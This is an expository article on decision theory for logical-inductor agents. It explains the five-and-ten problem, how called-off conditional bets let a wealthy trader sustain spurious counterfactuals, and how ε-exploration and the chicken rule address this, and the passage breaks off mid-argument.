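# Counterfactuals from forced exploration in logical-inductor agents

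## Agents, logical inductors and the question of untaken actions

Forced exploration is a rule that makes an agent take each of its available actions from time to time, whether or not the action looks best. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, the rule is used to address a problem with untaken actions. An agent that can reason about its own program may become certain that it will not take some action, and it then has no sound way to work out what would have happened if it had. Such an estimate is called a counterfactual, and exploration gives the agent data for forming one. The agents discussed here run on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them day by day. The problem is older than logical inductors and can be shown with a choice between two banknotes.

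### The five-and-ten problem

A program must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It values money and nothing else is at stake, so it should take the ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which credits the problem to Fallenstein (2013) and Garrabrant (2017), uses this choice to illustrate a difficulty for agents that treat themselves as part of their environment. Such an agent can learn how it will behave, and this knowledge makes it harder to work out what would happen if it behaved differently.

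Let A be the program's output and U the money it receives. The set-up guarantees that if A = 5 then U = 5, and that if A = 10 then U = 10. The program is deterministic, so its code already fixes which of the two it will output. Suppose the program proves from its own code that A = 10. Then "A = 5" is provably false, and in classical logic an if-then sentence with a false first half is true whatever its second half. So "if A = 5 then U = 5" is a theorem, but so are "if A = 5 then U = 0" and "if A = 5 then U = 1,000,000". The program has no logical reason to prefer the first, although that is obviously the one it should use.

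The GreaterWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version in which the reasoning goes wrong without any proof about the code. The program supposes that it will choose the $5. Because it knows that it optimises for money, it infers that the $5 must be the larger sum, and concludes that it should choose the $5 instead of the $10.

Questions with a false mathematical premise may still have answers. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Logical Induction*, the paper that introduced logical inductors, that mathematicians answer such questions all the time. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false is likely to mention non-modular elliptic curves and unlikely to reply that everything follows. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasonable answers to such questions among the things one might want from a good reasoner, but say it is unclear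 whether their algorithm gives them.

### Dividing by the probability of an action

One natural response is to replace proof with probability. The agent need not prove what follows from an action; it can ask how likely each outcome is given the action, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The standard definition of the probability of B given A is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

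If the agent is certain that it will not take the five, then P(A = 5) is 0. The probability that it takes the five and anything else happens is also 0, so any probability conditional on taking the five is 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Agency* stresses that the agent cannot remove the error by learning or thinking more. This is to be expected, since further thought about its own program will tend to make the agent surer of what it does.

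Conditional probabilities become unreliable well before the probability of the condition reaches zero. Suppose an agent gives action A a probability of 0.001, and gives A together with a good outcome B a probability of 0.0005. The conditional probability of B given A is then 0.5. If the joint probability should have been 0.0009, an error of only 0.0004, the conditional probability should have been 0.9. Had the probability of A been 0.5 and that of A and B 0.25, the same error would have changed the conditional probability only from 0.5 to 0.5008. Division multiplies an error in the numerator by 1/P(A), which is a thousand for the rare action and two for the common one. A reasoner with finite resources always makes some small errors, and these distort its conditional probabilities most for the actions it rarely takes.

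A separate worry remains even if the ratio is exact. The conditional describes the cases in which the action occurs, and these may differ from the case at hand, which is what the counterfactual is about. If someone asks what would happen if she walked off a cliff, the answer she needs is that she would be badly hurt. Conditional on her having walked off it, she is badly hurt and probably also had a brain lesion beforehand, since healthy people seldom do such things. Researchers disagree about how much conditionals and counterfactuals differ for agents built on logical inductors.

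Evidential and causal decision theory disagree on roughly this point. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take box B alone or take both box B and a second box that always holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that, on the evidential view, taking only box B makes it very likely that the predictor foresaw this, so the agent can expect about $1,000,000, compared with about $1,000 from taking both. A causal decision theorist takes both because the contents of the boxes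 are already fixed. Causal decision theorists therefore tend to leave with less money, which Oesterheld and Conitzer report as one argument against causal decision theory.

### Logical inductors

The agents described below are evidential in form, but they cannot use ordinary probabilities. Probability theory requires that if one sentence implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner cannot be uncertain about the result of any computation whose code and input it knows, including its own program. It therefore assigns probability zero to any action it will not take, and conditioning on that action means dividing by zero. The theory needs an account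 of sensible beliefs about computations that nobody has finished yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues base their logical inductor on an analogy with a stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n, the inductor sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 at which anyone may buy or sell that share. A price of 0.75 amounts to a probability of 75 per cent.

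A deductive process settles the bets. It is a growing list of sentences from which nothing is ever removed. In the paper's usual example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A sentence about a long computation may take an enormous number of days to appear, and the inductor is meant to arrive at sensible prices in the meantime.

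The participants in this market are traders. A trader is a strategy that, on each day, turns the history of prices up to and including that day's into a set of orders. An order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ, at prices of 40 and 30 cents, costs the trader 60 cents. Traders must meet two conditions. First, the time needed to produce the strategy for day n may grow only polynomially in n, which is what "efficiently computable" means here. Second, the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. The scheme would fail without this second condition, because prices and orders depend on each other. A strategy that bought a share at any price under 50 cents and switched to selling at 50 could leave no price at which the market balances. With continuous strategies, a balancing price exists.

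On any given day, many sentences are still undecided, so the value of a trader's holdings is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate that value under every assignment of true and false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the sentences on the list so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but rise above every ceiling. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose 50 cents on each share bought. After that, each new share is a certain gain of 50 cents, so the possible loss stops growing while the profit increases without limit.

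A logical inductor is defined as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits, a condition called the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable market that meets this criterion. Their construction simulates a growing population of traders and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find prices at which those traders together cannot make unlimited profits.

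The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. It also implies that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and each of them is provable, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If each sentence is refutable, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.

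All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if every one of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 is set to zero, the result is still a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not constrain any single day's prices, or any single decision that an agent bases on them. They describe the convergence bounds as uncomputable and the running time as abysmal. They also note that the algorithm does not make decisions, so anyone who wants an agent has to build it around the inductor.

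### An agent that consults the prices

Such an agent first needs a way to get market prices for sentences about its own choices. The language of arithmetic provides one, because it can describe any computer program, and we can write a sentence about a program's output without running the program. Let Aₙ be the program that makes the agent's choice on day n. The market treats "Aₙ = 5" like any other sentence, so it has a price on day n before the agent chooses.

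The program Aₙ may itself look up prices on day n, including the price of "Aₙ = 5", but this self-reference alone does not prevent a logical inductor from having sensible prices for what an agent will do. For example, a contrary agent might take the five exactly when the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below 0.5, so that a low price makes the sentence true and a high price makes it false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if each sentence is true exactly when its own day-n price in a logical inductor is below some threshold p, that price tends to p. For the contrary agent, the price settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on.

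The agent also needs expected values, since a price answers only yes-or-no questions. The paper defines these for quantities that provably lie between 0 and 1, so the first step is to rescale the utility. In the five-and-ten problem one can set Uₙ = Aₙ/10, which makes the five worth 0.5 and the ten worth 1. The expectation of a quantity X on day n is then an average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")]

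For example, if the market on day 10 assigns probability 1 to X being exactly 0.5, the five sentences from "X > 0" to "X > 0.4" have price 1 and the other five have price 0. Their average is 0.5, which matches the value of X. Replacing each price with its price conditional on A gives the conditional expectation Eₙ(X | A).

The basic agent compares two of these:

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

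Each day, the inductor sets its prices, and the agent then computes the two conditional expectations and takes the bill with the higher expectation. The deductive process later lists what the agent did and what it earned. This is evidential decision theory with market prices in place of probabilities. If both expectations were accurate, they would be 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten, and the agent would take the ten.

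Suppose it does so every day from some point on. A short program can list the sentences "Aₙ = 5", and after that point each can be refuted by running the agent. By the result on sequences of refutable sentences, the price of "Aₙ = 5" on day n tends to 0, even though no proof is available until long after that day. Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) then becomes a ratio whose denominator tends to 0, so logical uncertainty only postpones the difficulty of the five-and-ten problem.

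The paper's definition of conditional probability shows how little the number may mean at that point. Early on, an inductor may not have learned how "and" works for a given pair of sentences. It might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would give φ a conditional probability of 12 given ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 1, and they also set it to 1 whenever the condition has price 0. They call this second choice nonstandard but convenient, and it is harmless for their theorems. For an agent, it means that an action priced at exactly 0 gets a conditional expectation of 1, the maximum, whatever the action would actually bring, so taking the five would look as good as taking the ten.

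The paper's main theorem about conditionals does not help either. Under that theorem, conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ produces prices that form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. The basic agent conditions on a new sentence every day, so a theorem about a fixed ψ does not directly apply. Even if ψ is fixed as a single untaken action, such as "A₇ = 5" when the agent took the ten on day 7, the enlarged axioms contradict each other. Once the deductive process has listed both "A₇ = 5" and its negation, no assignment of true and false agrees with the list, so there is no way to value a trader's holdings. No trader can then make unlimited profits, so any prices satisfy the criterion.

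An agent that reliably takes the ten may not suffer much from a meaningless figure for the five, as long as that figure stays low. The dangerous case is when the agent takes the five every day and its figure for the ten is meaningless. The criterion allows this to continue forever, because a sufficiently wealthy trader can keep the conditional value of the ten near zero without losing money.

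## Why bets are cancelled when the condition is false, and what that allows

A logical inductor sells shares in sentences and has no separate market for "B given A", so a trader who wants to make that bet has to combine ordinary shares. The combination is worth nothing to either side if A turns out to be false, which is why a wrong conditional price can survive.

### Building the bet from ordinary shares

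Suppose that the price of A is 0.02 and the price of "A and B" is 0.005. The conditional price of B given A is then p = 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. A trader who thinks this too low buys one share of "A and B" and sells p shares of A, which here means a quarter of a share. The purchase costs 0.005 and the sale brings in 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, so the combination costs nothing on the day of the trade. Such a combination is a conditional contract, and it has three possible results:

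| What turns out true | One share of "A and B" bought | 0.25 shares of A sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are both true | +1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| A is true and B is false | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If A is true, the trader has in effect bought a share of B for 25 cents. If A is false, both parts of the contract are worthless, so the bet is cancelled and nobody wins or loses. A trader who thinks 0.25 is too high makes the opposite trades, which reverses every sign in the table.

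How often A is true determines how much a trader can earn by correcting a bad price, even though the price of A does not appear in the payoffs. Suppose B is true on 90% of the days when A is true. A trader who buys at 0.25 then gains an average of 0.65 on each day when A is true. Averaged over all days, the gain is 0.013 a day if A is true on one day in fifty, and 0.00013 a day if A is true on one day in five thousand. If A is never true, the trader earns nothing, however bad the price is.

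### De Finetti's called-off bets

The idea is much older than logical inductors. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as betting prices. As Hájek (2003) summarises his account in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, your probability for X is the price you regard as fair for a bet that pays 1 if X occurs and nothing otherwise. Your conditional probability for B given A is the price you regard as fair for a bet on B that is cancelled if A is false. *Handout for Phil 4300*, notes for a philosophy course, gives the payoffs of such a bet in terms of odds. At odds of 1:3 and a total stake of $1, the payoffs are 75 cents, −25 cents and 0, as in the table.

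De Finetti uses a Dutch book argument to justify setting the conditional price equal to the ratio of the two ordinary prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Suppose someone accepts the prices above for A and for "A and B" but will pay 0.4 for a called-off bet on B given A. An opponent sells her that bet and uses ordinary shares to build the same bet at a price of 0.25. If A and B are both true, the opponent loses 0.6 on the first bet and gains 0.75 on the second. If A is true and B is false, the opponent gains 0.4 on the first and loses 0.25 on the second. The opponent therefore gains 0.15 if A is true and breaks even if A is false.

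To make the profit certain, the opponent also sells 0.15 shares of A at 0.02 per share, receiving 0.003. If A is true, the opponent pays out 0.15 on this sale, which uses up the earlier gain, and if A is false it pays nothing. The opponent keeps the 0.003 in either case.

The guaranteed profit is the price of A multiplied by the gap between the two conditional prices. It shrinks as the price of A falls, and disappears when that price is zero. No conditional price then leads to a sure loss, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

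This gap in the argument matters little when the bettors cannot influence the condition. If two people bet on a cricket match and agree to cancel the bet if it rains, the price of the bet does not affect the weather. But when an agent consults a logical inductor, the condition is the agent's own action, and the agent uses the conditional price to help decide whether to take it.

### The wealthy trader

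*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) uses this to describe a logical inductor that makes the basic agent take the five every day. The payoffs are those of the five-and-ten problem. The market resembles the one Garrabrant and colleagues constructed for the original paper, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth.

This trader spends its money keeping Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) near 0.5, which is correct, and Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) near 0, although the ten is worth 1. It buys conditional contracts when their price is below its target and sells them when it is above. The other traders have too little money to move the prices far.

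Each expectation averages several conditional prices, so these orders cover many contracts. On day 10, the wealthy trader sells contracts on the ten sentences from "U₁₀ > 0" to "U₁₀ > 0.9" until each conditional price is close to 0. If the agent then took the ten, every sentence would be true and the trader would lose almost a dollar per contract.

The agent's estimate is near 0.5 for the five and near 0 for the ten, so it takes the five. The next day, the deductive process lists the agent's choice and its payoff. The contracts conditional on the five pay what the trader expected, so the trader breaks even on them, and the contracts conditional on the ten are void. The trader has as much money as before and places the same orders again. As this continues, Aₙ tends to 5, whereas a sensible decision procedure would make it tend to 10.

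The trader can sustain a false price only for the ten. If it also held the expectation for the five at 0.9, the agent would still take the five, but the bets would settle at 0.5. The trader would then lose about 0.4 per unit staked each day until it no longer dominated the market. It loses nothing on its false price for the ten, because that price keeps the agent from taking the ten and the bets are cancelled. A false belief about an untaken action that survives in this way is a spurious counterfactual. Garrabrant regards the example as another form of a known fault in agents that act on proofs.

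### Why the market still counts as a logical inductor

Even a trader that knows the ten is worth 1 does not exploit the market by buying a fixed number of the underpriced contracts each day. When it buys them, the deductive process has not yet listed the agent's choice, so the value of its holdings has to allow for the possibility that the agent takes the ten, in which case the contracts would pay well. A day later the list contains "Aₙ = 5", and the contracts are worth 0 under every assignment of true and false that agrees with the list. The trader never has more than one day's contracts open, so its possible profit stays below a fixed ceiling.

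The original construction also allows unequal starting wealth. It gives every trader some initial budget, and its proof works for any division of a finite total, as long as each trader gets a share. A trader that keeps making losing bets eventually loses its influence, but the wealthy trader's bets on the ten never lose.

The paper's accuracy results do not rule out the false price either. In one of them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider combinations of shares whose true value the inductor can learn in time. They show that the average difference between price and true value tends to 0 over any infinite series of days that a suitable rule can pick out from the market's prices. A conditional contract at the going price costs 0 by construction, and it is worth 0 on every day when the condition is false. The difference for a contract conditional on an action the agent never takes is therefore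 exactly 0 each day, whatever the conditional price.

The construction depends on when results arrive. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process computes Aₙ and Uₙ in time for day n + 1. If the results took a hundred days, the wealthy trader would have a hundred days of bets open at once. Under some assignments not yet excluded, the agent took the ten on all those days, and the trader would owe money on every bet. A trader's budget limits what it may risk, so it would have to spread its wealth over the open bets and would have less influence on each day's prices.

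Under the paper's usual limit of n characters per proof on day n, the agent's choice would appear much later than the day it is made, because a proof of it has to reproduce the long calculation of that day's prices. But the definition of a deductive process also allows a list that adds the agent's choice and payoff the next day. If results come more slowly, Garrabrant suggests having the trader bet only on days far enough apart for each bet to settle before the next. The agent would then take the five on infinitely many days, though not necessarily on all of them.

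### Using what the market can prove

In the five-and-ten problem, the statement "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" follows directly from the definition of the payoff, so it can be proved without running the agent. The inductor in this example fails to use this fact. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it noted that agents with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops, do not need to be forced into unlikely actions. He suggested that the problem might therefore lie in the approximation rather than in the ideal that logical inductors approximate.

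Sam Eisenstat replied that two additions would solve this example. The first gives every sentence the deductive process has already proved a probability of exactly 1. The second makes each day's prices propositionally consistent, so they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on that day rather than only in the long run.

The sentence "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ > 0.9", for example, has a short proof, so its price is 1. Consistency then requires a price of 0 for "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not above 0.9", so "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ > 0.9" must have the same price as "Aₙ = 10". As long as that price is positive, however small, the conditional price of "Uₙ > 0.9" given "Aₙ = 10" is exactly 1. The same reasoning sets the expectation for the ten at 1 and the expectation for the five at 0.5, so the agent takes the ten. The wealthy trader cannot interfere by moving these prices, because the proofs fix them.

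An ordinary logical inductor also learns the connection between Aₙ and Uₙ, but only in the weaker sense that the difference between Pₙ("Aₙ = 10") and Pₙ("Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ > 0.9") tends to 0. If the agent never takes the ten, both prices tend to 0 anyway, so their difference does too. On a day when the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.00001, the difference is less than 0.001, but the conditional price, which is the second divided by the first, is 0.01 when it should be 1. Eisenstat's additions work because they remove the error entirely.

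Eisenstat did not offer the two additions as a general solution. He explained that the research is aimed at decisions in which the agent cannot prove, with the computing power it has, what an action would bring, and must generalise from experience. The five-and-ten problem is only a simple illustration. Suppose instead that the ten-dollar bill is genuine only if some very long computation returns an even number, and that it always does, though nobody has a general proof. On day n, the deductive process has no theorem connecting the ten with its payoff, so the two additions do not constrain the conditional price. The agent could learn the pattern by taking the ten and seeing what it gets, but the wealthy trader's prices stop it from doing so. Eisenstat thought such problems would need new ideas beyond those developed for agents with oracles.

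### Raising the probability of an action

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether one could fix the market without changing the agent. He proposed adding well-funded traders before each decision to bet on every outcome, so that each action's probability stayed at or above some small ε. He hoped this would make the troublesome trader lose its wealth.

Eisenstat answered that a conditional contract is void whenever its condition fails, so the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the action. This is true even if the market gives the action a noticeable probability. In the first example, if the price of A rises from 0.02 to 0.1 and the price of "A and B" rises from 0.005 to 0.025, the conditional price is still 0.25. The contract still costs nothing to enter and pays 0 when A is false.

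The new traders would do worse than the one they were meant to ruin. To hold the price of "Aₙ = 10" at 0.1, they would have to buy shares every day at 10 cents that turn out to be worthless. Anyone could make 10 cents a day by selling them one share. If outside money kept the price up forever, such a seller would exploit the market, which would then no longer be a logical inductor. A higher price would reduce the effect of small errors, since dividing by 0.1 magnifies them less than dividing by 0.001 does. But it would not help with the wealthy trader's price, which is a deliberate bet with the same payoffs at any price of A.

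William_S also asked how representative the wealthy trader is. Garrabrant shows only that some logical inductor behaves this way, and with a different starting distribution of wealth the market might well price the ten correctly. Eisenstat conceded that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often use something like worst-case analysis, with an adversarial trader that happens to have enough wealth. He expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. Part of his reason was an argument about the universal prior, a theoretical prediction method that weighs all computable hypotheses. The argument is that some of those hypotheses might predict well in order to gain influence over the predictor's later decisions. Even without an adversary, the example shows that the induction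 criterion alone does not guarantee good choices. An agent that relies on it needs either a favourable starting market or additional evidence about the ten.

### Conditional probability without the ratio

One might instead question the definition of conditional probability, since the trouble began with a ratio whose denominator goes to zero. Hájek argues that this ratio is an inadequate definition even for ordinary purposes. Suppose someone picks a point at random from the surface of a perfect sphere. The probability that it lies on the equator is 0, because a line has no area. If it lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, but the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

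In some of his examples, Hájek cites several philosophers who hold that a person deciding what to do need not, or even cannot, assign probabilities to her own options. Huw Price, for instance, thought it absurd for someone deciding whether to act to rely on how confident she is that she will. If she assigns no probabilities to her options, the conditional probabilities in her expected-utility calculation cannot be ratios, because those missing probabilities would be the denominators.

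Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion and define the probability of A as its probability given something necessarily true. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, among others, worked out axioms for functions of this kind, which take two arguments, the sentence and the condition. Popper's multiplication axiom yields the familiar rule as a product:

P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

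When P(A) is positive, dividing both sides of the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B | A) P(A), by P(A) gives P(B | A) as the ratio P(A and B) / P(A). When P(A) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever the value of P(B | A). P(B | A) still has a value, so the agent avoids an undefined expression, but the product rule does not determine that value.

Other axioms fix some of these values. Given A, both A and anything that follows logically from it have probability 1. If the rule Uₙ = Aₙ/10 counts as necessary, a Popper function therefore assigns the correct payoff to taking the ten. But the agent's program is arithmetic too. If the function also treats everything that follows from the program as necessary, then "Aₙ = 10" is a contradiction whenever the agent takes the five. In Popper's system, every sentence has probability 1 given a contradiction, so "Uₙ = 0" and "Uₙ = 1" are both certain given the ten,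 which is the five-and-ten problem restated in terms of probability.

Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, doubts that we need probabilities conditional on something already ruled out. Hájek holds that the probability of tails given tails is 1 even after a coin has landed heads. Easwaran replies that this number has no clear meaning or use, and that outcomes conditional on acts a person did not perform are irrelevant to decision theory. He takes cases such as the equator more seriously, because the condition has probability 0 but remains possible. His reply fits decisions already made, but the agent on day n has yet to choose, and it has to compare the five with the ten even if its market is almost certain which it will take.

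He also suggests that an action might be a background to the probabilities rather than a condition within them. Each action would then have its own probability function, and the agent would not need to assign the action a probability. This would remove the division by the action's probability, but it would not explain how the agent arrives at the function for an action it never takes.

A market could adopt Hájek's proposal by trading called-off bets directly, with a price for every pair of sentences. The agent would then always have a value for taking the ten, even if the price of "Aₙ = 10" were exactly 0. But the wealthy trader could still offer to sell bets conditional on taking the ten for almost nothing, and as long as the agent took the five, both sides would call them off the next day.

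## Forced exploration and how it makes conditional expectations accurate

The wealthy trader keeps its money because the agent never takes the ten, so the usual fix is to make the agent take it occasionally. Under ε-exploration, a rule forces each action with a small fixed probability ε, whatever the agent expects from it. Garrabrant considers this fix in the post that describes the trader. An agent that conditions on an action it normally avoids would then have some data from earlier days, when simpler versions of itself took that action at random. But the agent is a deterministic program, so the rule needs a substitute for a coin flip.

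### A trigger that traders cannot predict

One substitute is a pseudorandom trigger, a fixed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the time to carry it out. Garrabrant and colleagues often use digits of π. They pick the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that an efficient program has no apparent way to predict the digits. On day n, an agent could compute two digits of π at such a position. It would take the ten if they are 00, the five if they are 11, and otherwise compare its conditional expectations as before. Each forced action should then come up on about one day in a hundred, so ε is 0.01. The agent has to do the calculation itself, so it needs far more computing time than the traders have.

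The trigger would not work if traders could predict it. Suppose the agent took the ten on every hundredth day. The wealthy trader could then price the ten correctly on those days and near zero on all the others. Its false bets would all be void, and the agent would take the five on 99 days out of 100 forever. If the trigger is unpredictable, the trader has to bet before it can tell whether the bet will count.

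Garrabrant and colleagues define pseudorandomness to rule out such tricks. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p on every infinite set of days that an efficient rule can select, including rules that respond continuously to market prices. In their theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies, they prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p if the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, a program can write out the sentences efficiently, and each sentence is provable or refutable. The market should therefore learn to price "the trigger forces the ten today" at about 0.01. For a trigger based on the digits of π, this assumes that the digits are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved.

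### Predicting oneself and doing the opposite

The agent can also use the market itself as its coin. The basic component is the contrary agent described earlier, which does the opposite of what the market predicts. Garrabrant has built an exploring agent from this component in several steps. In his version the agent goes left or right each day, and then wins or loses. The simplest rule has no goal at all:

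Aₙ = left if Pₙ(Aₙ = left) < 1/2, and Aₙ = right otherwise.

The price of "left" tends to 1/2 because a trader could otherwise exploit it. Suppose the price is above 0.6 on infinitely many days. A trader can buy shares of "right" on only those days, for less than 40 cents each. The agent goes right whenever the price of "left" is at least 0.5, so every share pays a dollar. The trader more than doubles its stake each time, which no logical inductor allows. The same argument works for any threshold above 1/2, and a mirror-image argument works for any threshold below it.

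A different bet constrains how often the agent goes left. If it went left on 70% of days in the long run, a trader could buy "left" every day at about 50 cents and earn an average of 20 cents a day. The share of left days therefore cannot converge to anything other than 1/2, though it may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues' recurring unbiasedness theorem guarantees only that the share comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often. The agent might go left for a very long stretch and then right for an even longer one, as long as no trader can profit from predicting the changes.

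Replacing 1/2 with another number p gives an agent that goes left with probability p in the same sense, so the agent now has a coin with any bias it needs. The next agent tries to win. Let Wₙ mean that it wins on day n:

Aₙ = left if Pₙ(Wₙ | Aₙ = left) > Pₙ(Wₙ | Aₙ = right), and Aₙ = right otherwise.

Garrabrant tests this agent on a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The agent should go left, but it may go right forever. The market can correctly estimate a 1/2 chance of winning if the agent goes right, and wrongly estimate almost no chance if it goes left. Bets on the estimate for left are always void because the agent never goes left, just as the wealthy trader's bets on the ten are always void.

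The exploring agent checks two conditions before it compares the actions:

1. If Pₙ(Aₙ = left) < ε, go left.
2. Otherwise, if Pₙ(Aₙ = right) < ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional probability of winning.

Suppose the agent prefers right every day. It then goes left exactly when the price of "left" is below ε, so it behaves like the biased coin and goes left with probability ε. Market prices come to reflect that left always wins, and the agent switches to preferring left. From then on it goes right only when the second condition forces it to. With ε at 0.01, it wins 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent stuck on right.

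The last agent in the series keeps the two exploration conditions but replaces the comparison. It asks how likely it is to have gone left, given that it won, and goes left with that probability. If x is its probability of going left, it wins by going left with probability x and by going right with probability (1 − x)/2. The probability that it went left, given that it won, is therefore

x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

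Each day's prices have to match what the agent will do that day, so repeatedly applying the formula 2x/(1 + x), which takes x from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5, does not describe how the agent changes over time. Without exploration, x would have to equal 2x/(1 + x), which happens only when x is 0 or 1. The exploration conditions keep x between 0.01 and 0.99. At 0.01 the formula gives about 0.02, so the agent would go left more often than the price predicted, and traders would push the price up. The only stable value is 0.99, where the formula gives a higher value but the second exploration condition prevents any further increase. This agent therefore behaves like the one that compares the two actions directly.

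### Why the false price cannot last

Exploration defeats the wealthy trader because it causes some of the trader's bets on the ten to settle. In a simplified case, the trader starts with 50 and loses 1 each time a bet settles. If ε is 0.01, the agent takes the ten on about one day in a hundred, so the trader runs out of money after 50 settled bets, or about 5,000 days. Without exploration, the trader would still have its 50 after a million days.

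In a real market, the trader would reduce its bets as its wealth fell. If it lost 2% of its remaining wealth each time, it would still have about 36% of its original wealth after 50 losses. But the money it loses goes to traders who bet that the ten is valuable, and the false price collapses once they outweigh it. The agent then prefers the ten and takes it almost every day, so any remaining bets against the ten lose almost every day.

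A more general argument holds regardless of how wealth is distributed among the traders. As described earlier, the gap between the prices of "Aₙ = 10" and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ > 0.9" tends to zero. If both prices also tended to zero, this would not determine their ratio, but exploration keeps the price of "Aₙ = 10" at about 0.01 or more. Once the gap is below 0.0001, the conditional price of "Uₙ > 0.9" given "Aₙ = 10" must be at least about 0.99. The agent's expectation for taking the ten therefore approaches its true value.

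When payoffs vary unpredictably, no theorem connects the action with the outcome, so another result is needed. In the left-right game, the market has to learn that right wins half the time. The accuracy result discussed earlier covers such cases. Garrabrant and colleagues call it unbiasedness from feedback, and it says that the average difference between price and true value tends to zero. It requires that a program can efficiently use the market's prices to specify the combinations and select the days, and that the axioms settle what each combination is worth. The selected days must also be far enough apart for an efficient program to work out the result of each bet before the next one.

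A contract on winning, conditional on going right, costs nothing at the current conditional price p, so by the theorem its average payoff over the selected days must tend to zero. As before, this does not constrain p if the agent never goes right. If the agent goes right on at least 1% of the selected days, the average payoff over the days when it goes right must also tend to zero, so p must be accurate on average over those days. Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out, because a rule can select, for example, only the days when p is below 0.4.

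Proofs of what the agent did may arrive late, so the selected days may have to be very far apart. Without timely feedback, recurring unbiasedness guarantees only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often. Garrabrant similarly claims only that the lower density of days on which the exploring agent takes the five is at most ε. That is, the running share of such days keeps returning to about ε or less, but it may rise in between.

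### What exploration costs

If the share does settle at 0.01, the agent earns an average of 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 a day, compared with $10 for an agent that always takes the ten. Exploration costs ε times the difference between the two bills, or five cents a day. An ε of 0.001 would reduce this to half a cent, but the trader in the simplified case would then last about 50,000 days.

Exploration costs little here only because the worse action is nearly as good as the better one. If the forced action lost $1,000,000, taking it on one day in a hundred would cost an average of $10,000 a day. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem with the repair, since an agent that makes many decisions could face disaster in one of them. Lowering ε over time would reduce the expected loss, though the agent must still explore often enough for the market to learn.

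### The chicken rule

Agents that rely on proofs have a similar problem, and it has a similar fix. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its program behaved in a certain way. This agent knows its own code and that of its environment. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form "if A = a then U = u", and once it has one for each action, it takes the action with the highest u. It also has a halting oracle, which it can use to check whether any given sentence is provable.

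In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent can end up taking the five because of a spurious proof. The argument goes as follows:

1. PA proves that if A = 5 then U = 5, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose that "A = 5" is provable. Then "A ≠ 10" is provable too, since the program has only one output.
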